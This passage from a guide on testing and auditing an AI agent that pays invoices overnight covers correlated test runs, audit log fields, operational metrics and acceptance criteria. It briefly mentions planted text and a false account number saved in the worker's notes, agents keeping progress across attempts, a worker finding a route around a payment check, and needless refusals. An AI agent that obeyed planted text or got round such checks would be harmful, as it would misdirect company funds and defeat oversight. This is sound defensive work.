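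Repeated runs may not be independent. If ordinary code makes the decision, 300 identical runs may provide little more information than one. Runs with a language model vary more, but they still share the same task and instructions. In a pilot, Li and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task, where 0 means the runs are unrelated and 1 means they always agree, so they counted tasks rather than runs as the independent units.

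A standard correction shows how much this can matter. If a reviewer runs 12 scenarios 25 times each and the same correlation applies, the 300 runs carry about as much information as

300 / (1 + 24 × 0.48) ≈ 24

independent ones. With no failures, the upper limit would be about 12% instead of 1%. The true correlation for Dana's job could be higher or lower, so this is only a rough guide. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that on realistic benchmarks, confidence intervals that ignore such correlations can miss the true value more than half the time.

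A record of failed attempts at a dangerous task can also be weaker evidence of safety if the worker keeps notes between nights. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a record shows about an agent that gets many attempts. In its example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The record is enough to limit the risk of completing the task to 1% over 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but over only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

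A false account number saved in the worker's notes, as described earlier, would be progress of this kind. Restoring the saved state after every run would hide that progress, so some tests should run several nights in a row with the notes left in place.

The value of a clean result also depends on whether the reviewer would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that whenever a study finds no harm, researchers ask how thorough its detection methods were. The reviewer can test the comparison by deliberately making an unauthorized payment and checking that it is found. Someone other than the system's developers should write the comparison, because developers who misunderstood the policy could repeat their mistake in it and miss a wrong payment.

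The number of test runs worth doing depends on what enforces the rule. If the payment service compares bank details in ordinary code, a few well-chosen cases and a review of that code provide better evidence than hundreds of repeats. If the system relies on the model to ignore planted text, the reviewer has to try many different texts and test again whenever the company changes the model.

### Logs an auditor can use

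An auditor has to reconstruct individual payments months later, after the worker and its tokens are gone. The log entry for invoice 87 could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | task-7731 |
| User | Dana |
| Agent | invoice-agent, version 12 |
| Worker | payment-worker-3 |
| Grant and version | grant-58c1, version 1 |
| Approval | Dana, 17:00, for matched invoices under $500 and bank accounts on file |
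| Time of last check | Grant in force: 02:26:03; bank details: 02:26:03; Dana's right to pay: 17:00:12 |
| Decision | Allowed under payment policy 31 |
| Exact effect | $215.00 to the account ending in 2208, for invoice 87, at 02:26:04 |

The entry shows the auditor why the company made this payment almost eight hours after Dana lost her rights. The worker relied on Dana's approval, and the payment service confirmed that her grant was still in force. But nobody had checked her right to pay since 17:00, and nobody else had approved the payment, so it was unauthorized. The auditor can search for the task ID to find every other payment with the same fault. This payment would have been authorized if the approval field had shown the head of accounts approving it at 19:00.

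The log needs a separate time for each check. A single entry such as "authorization checked at 02:26:03" would give the correct time for the grant check but would not show that Dana's rights were last checked earlier.

Kolhe describes a similar question from an auditor. An agent accessed customer data on day 45, although the employee had left on day 30 and the task had ended on day 10. Kolhe rightly rejects the answer that the token was valid for 90 days, and prefers the answer that the system revoked the token on day 10 and logged all access. That is good practice, but it doesn't explain how the agent accessed the data on day 45. The company would still have to find out which credential the agent used that day and who had allowed it.

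The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging similar fields, plus the reason for each decision. It also wants companies to be able to find out which agents were active in a given period and what permissions they had then. The log has to keep old versions of grants and policies, because the current version may not explain an earlier payment.

The payment service should record the effect, and each service that makes a check should record its own result. If the worker wrote the whole entry, a compromised worker could invent an approval. The OWASP chapter also requires a log that reveals tampering. One method is to include in each entry a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next.

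### Measures to watch in operation

Tests can't cover every change that happens after launch. These measures can reveal problems while the system is in use:

- *Age of the authorization decision at commit.* This is the time between the oldest required check and the payment. For invoice 87 it is almost nine and a half hours, even though two of the checks were a second old. The company should track the longest age as well as the average, because thousands of fresh decisions can hide one stale one.
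- *Jobs whose owner is inactive or has changed role.* The company can compare its list of queued and scheduled jobs with the staff directory. Dana's job would appear at 18:30, seven and a half hours before the worker started.
- *Time from revocation to the last effect.* The payment records show how long payments continued after somebody withdrew a grant. Regular drills are useful here, since real withdrawals may be rare.
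- *Refusals at the payment service, by reason.* A sudden rise may mean that a policy is too strict or that someone is attacking the system. A fall to zero may mean that the worker has found a route around the check.
- *Payments with an incomplete log entry.* The target is zero, because nobody can tell afterwards whether such a payment was authorized.

### Accepting or rejecting a design

A company should accept a design for overnight payments only if it meets all of these conditions:

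- No test case produces an unauthorized payment, including the case in which the reviewer withdraws the grant after the worker's last check.
- The job still pays in the control case, under a valid alternative grant, and after an irrelevant change.
- Every route to a payment passes through the same check.
- Ordinary code, not the model, identifies the user, confirms the match and decides whether the payment may go ahead.
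- An auditor can explain any payment from the logs alone.
- The company can stop the job within a time it has set in advance, and can confirm from the payment records that no more money leaves.

One unauthorized payment is enough to reject the design until the developers have found and fixed the cause, even if every other run was clean. Needless refusals are less serious, since a person can pay the invoices in the morning. But the developers should still fix them, because staff who see many of them may ask for the check to be turned off.

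Level 1 of the OWASP chapter requires human approval for financial transfers and limits on what an agent's tools may do. Level 2 adds single-use approvals that expire, a fresh authorization decision on every call, and separate checks of the user's and the agent's rights. A system that meets only level 1 could fail several of the cases above. Even level 2 does not explicitly require the authorization decision and the payment to happen in one step, so reviewers still have to test what happens when permission is withdrawn between the two.

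When the bank or another outside service can't check the grant at the commit, the company can let the job match invoices and prepare payments overnight, then have someone with payment rights release them in the morning. If the company still wants automatic payments, it should limit them to known suppliers and to a nightly total it could afford to lose. After introducing a new model, tool, policy or payment route, it should test the system again before the next unattended run.
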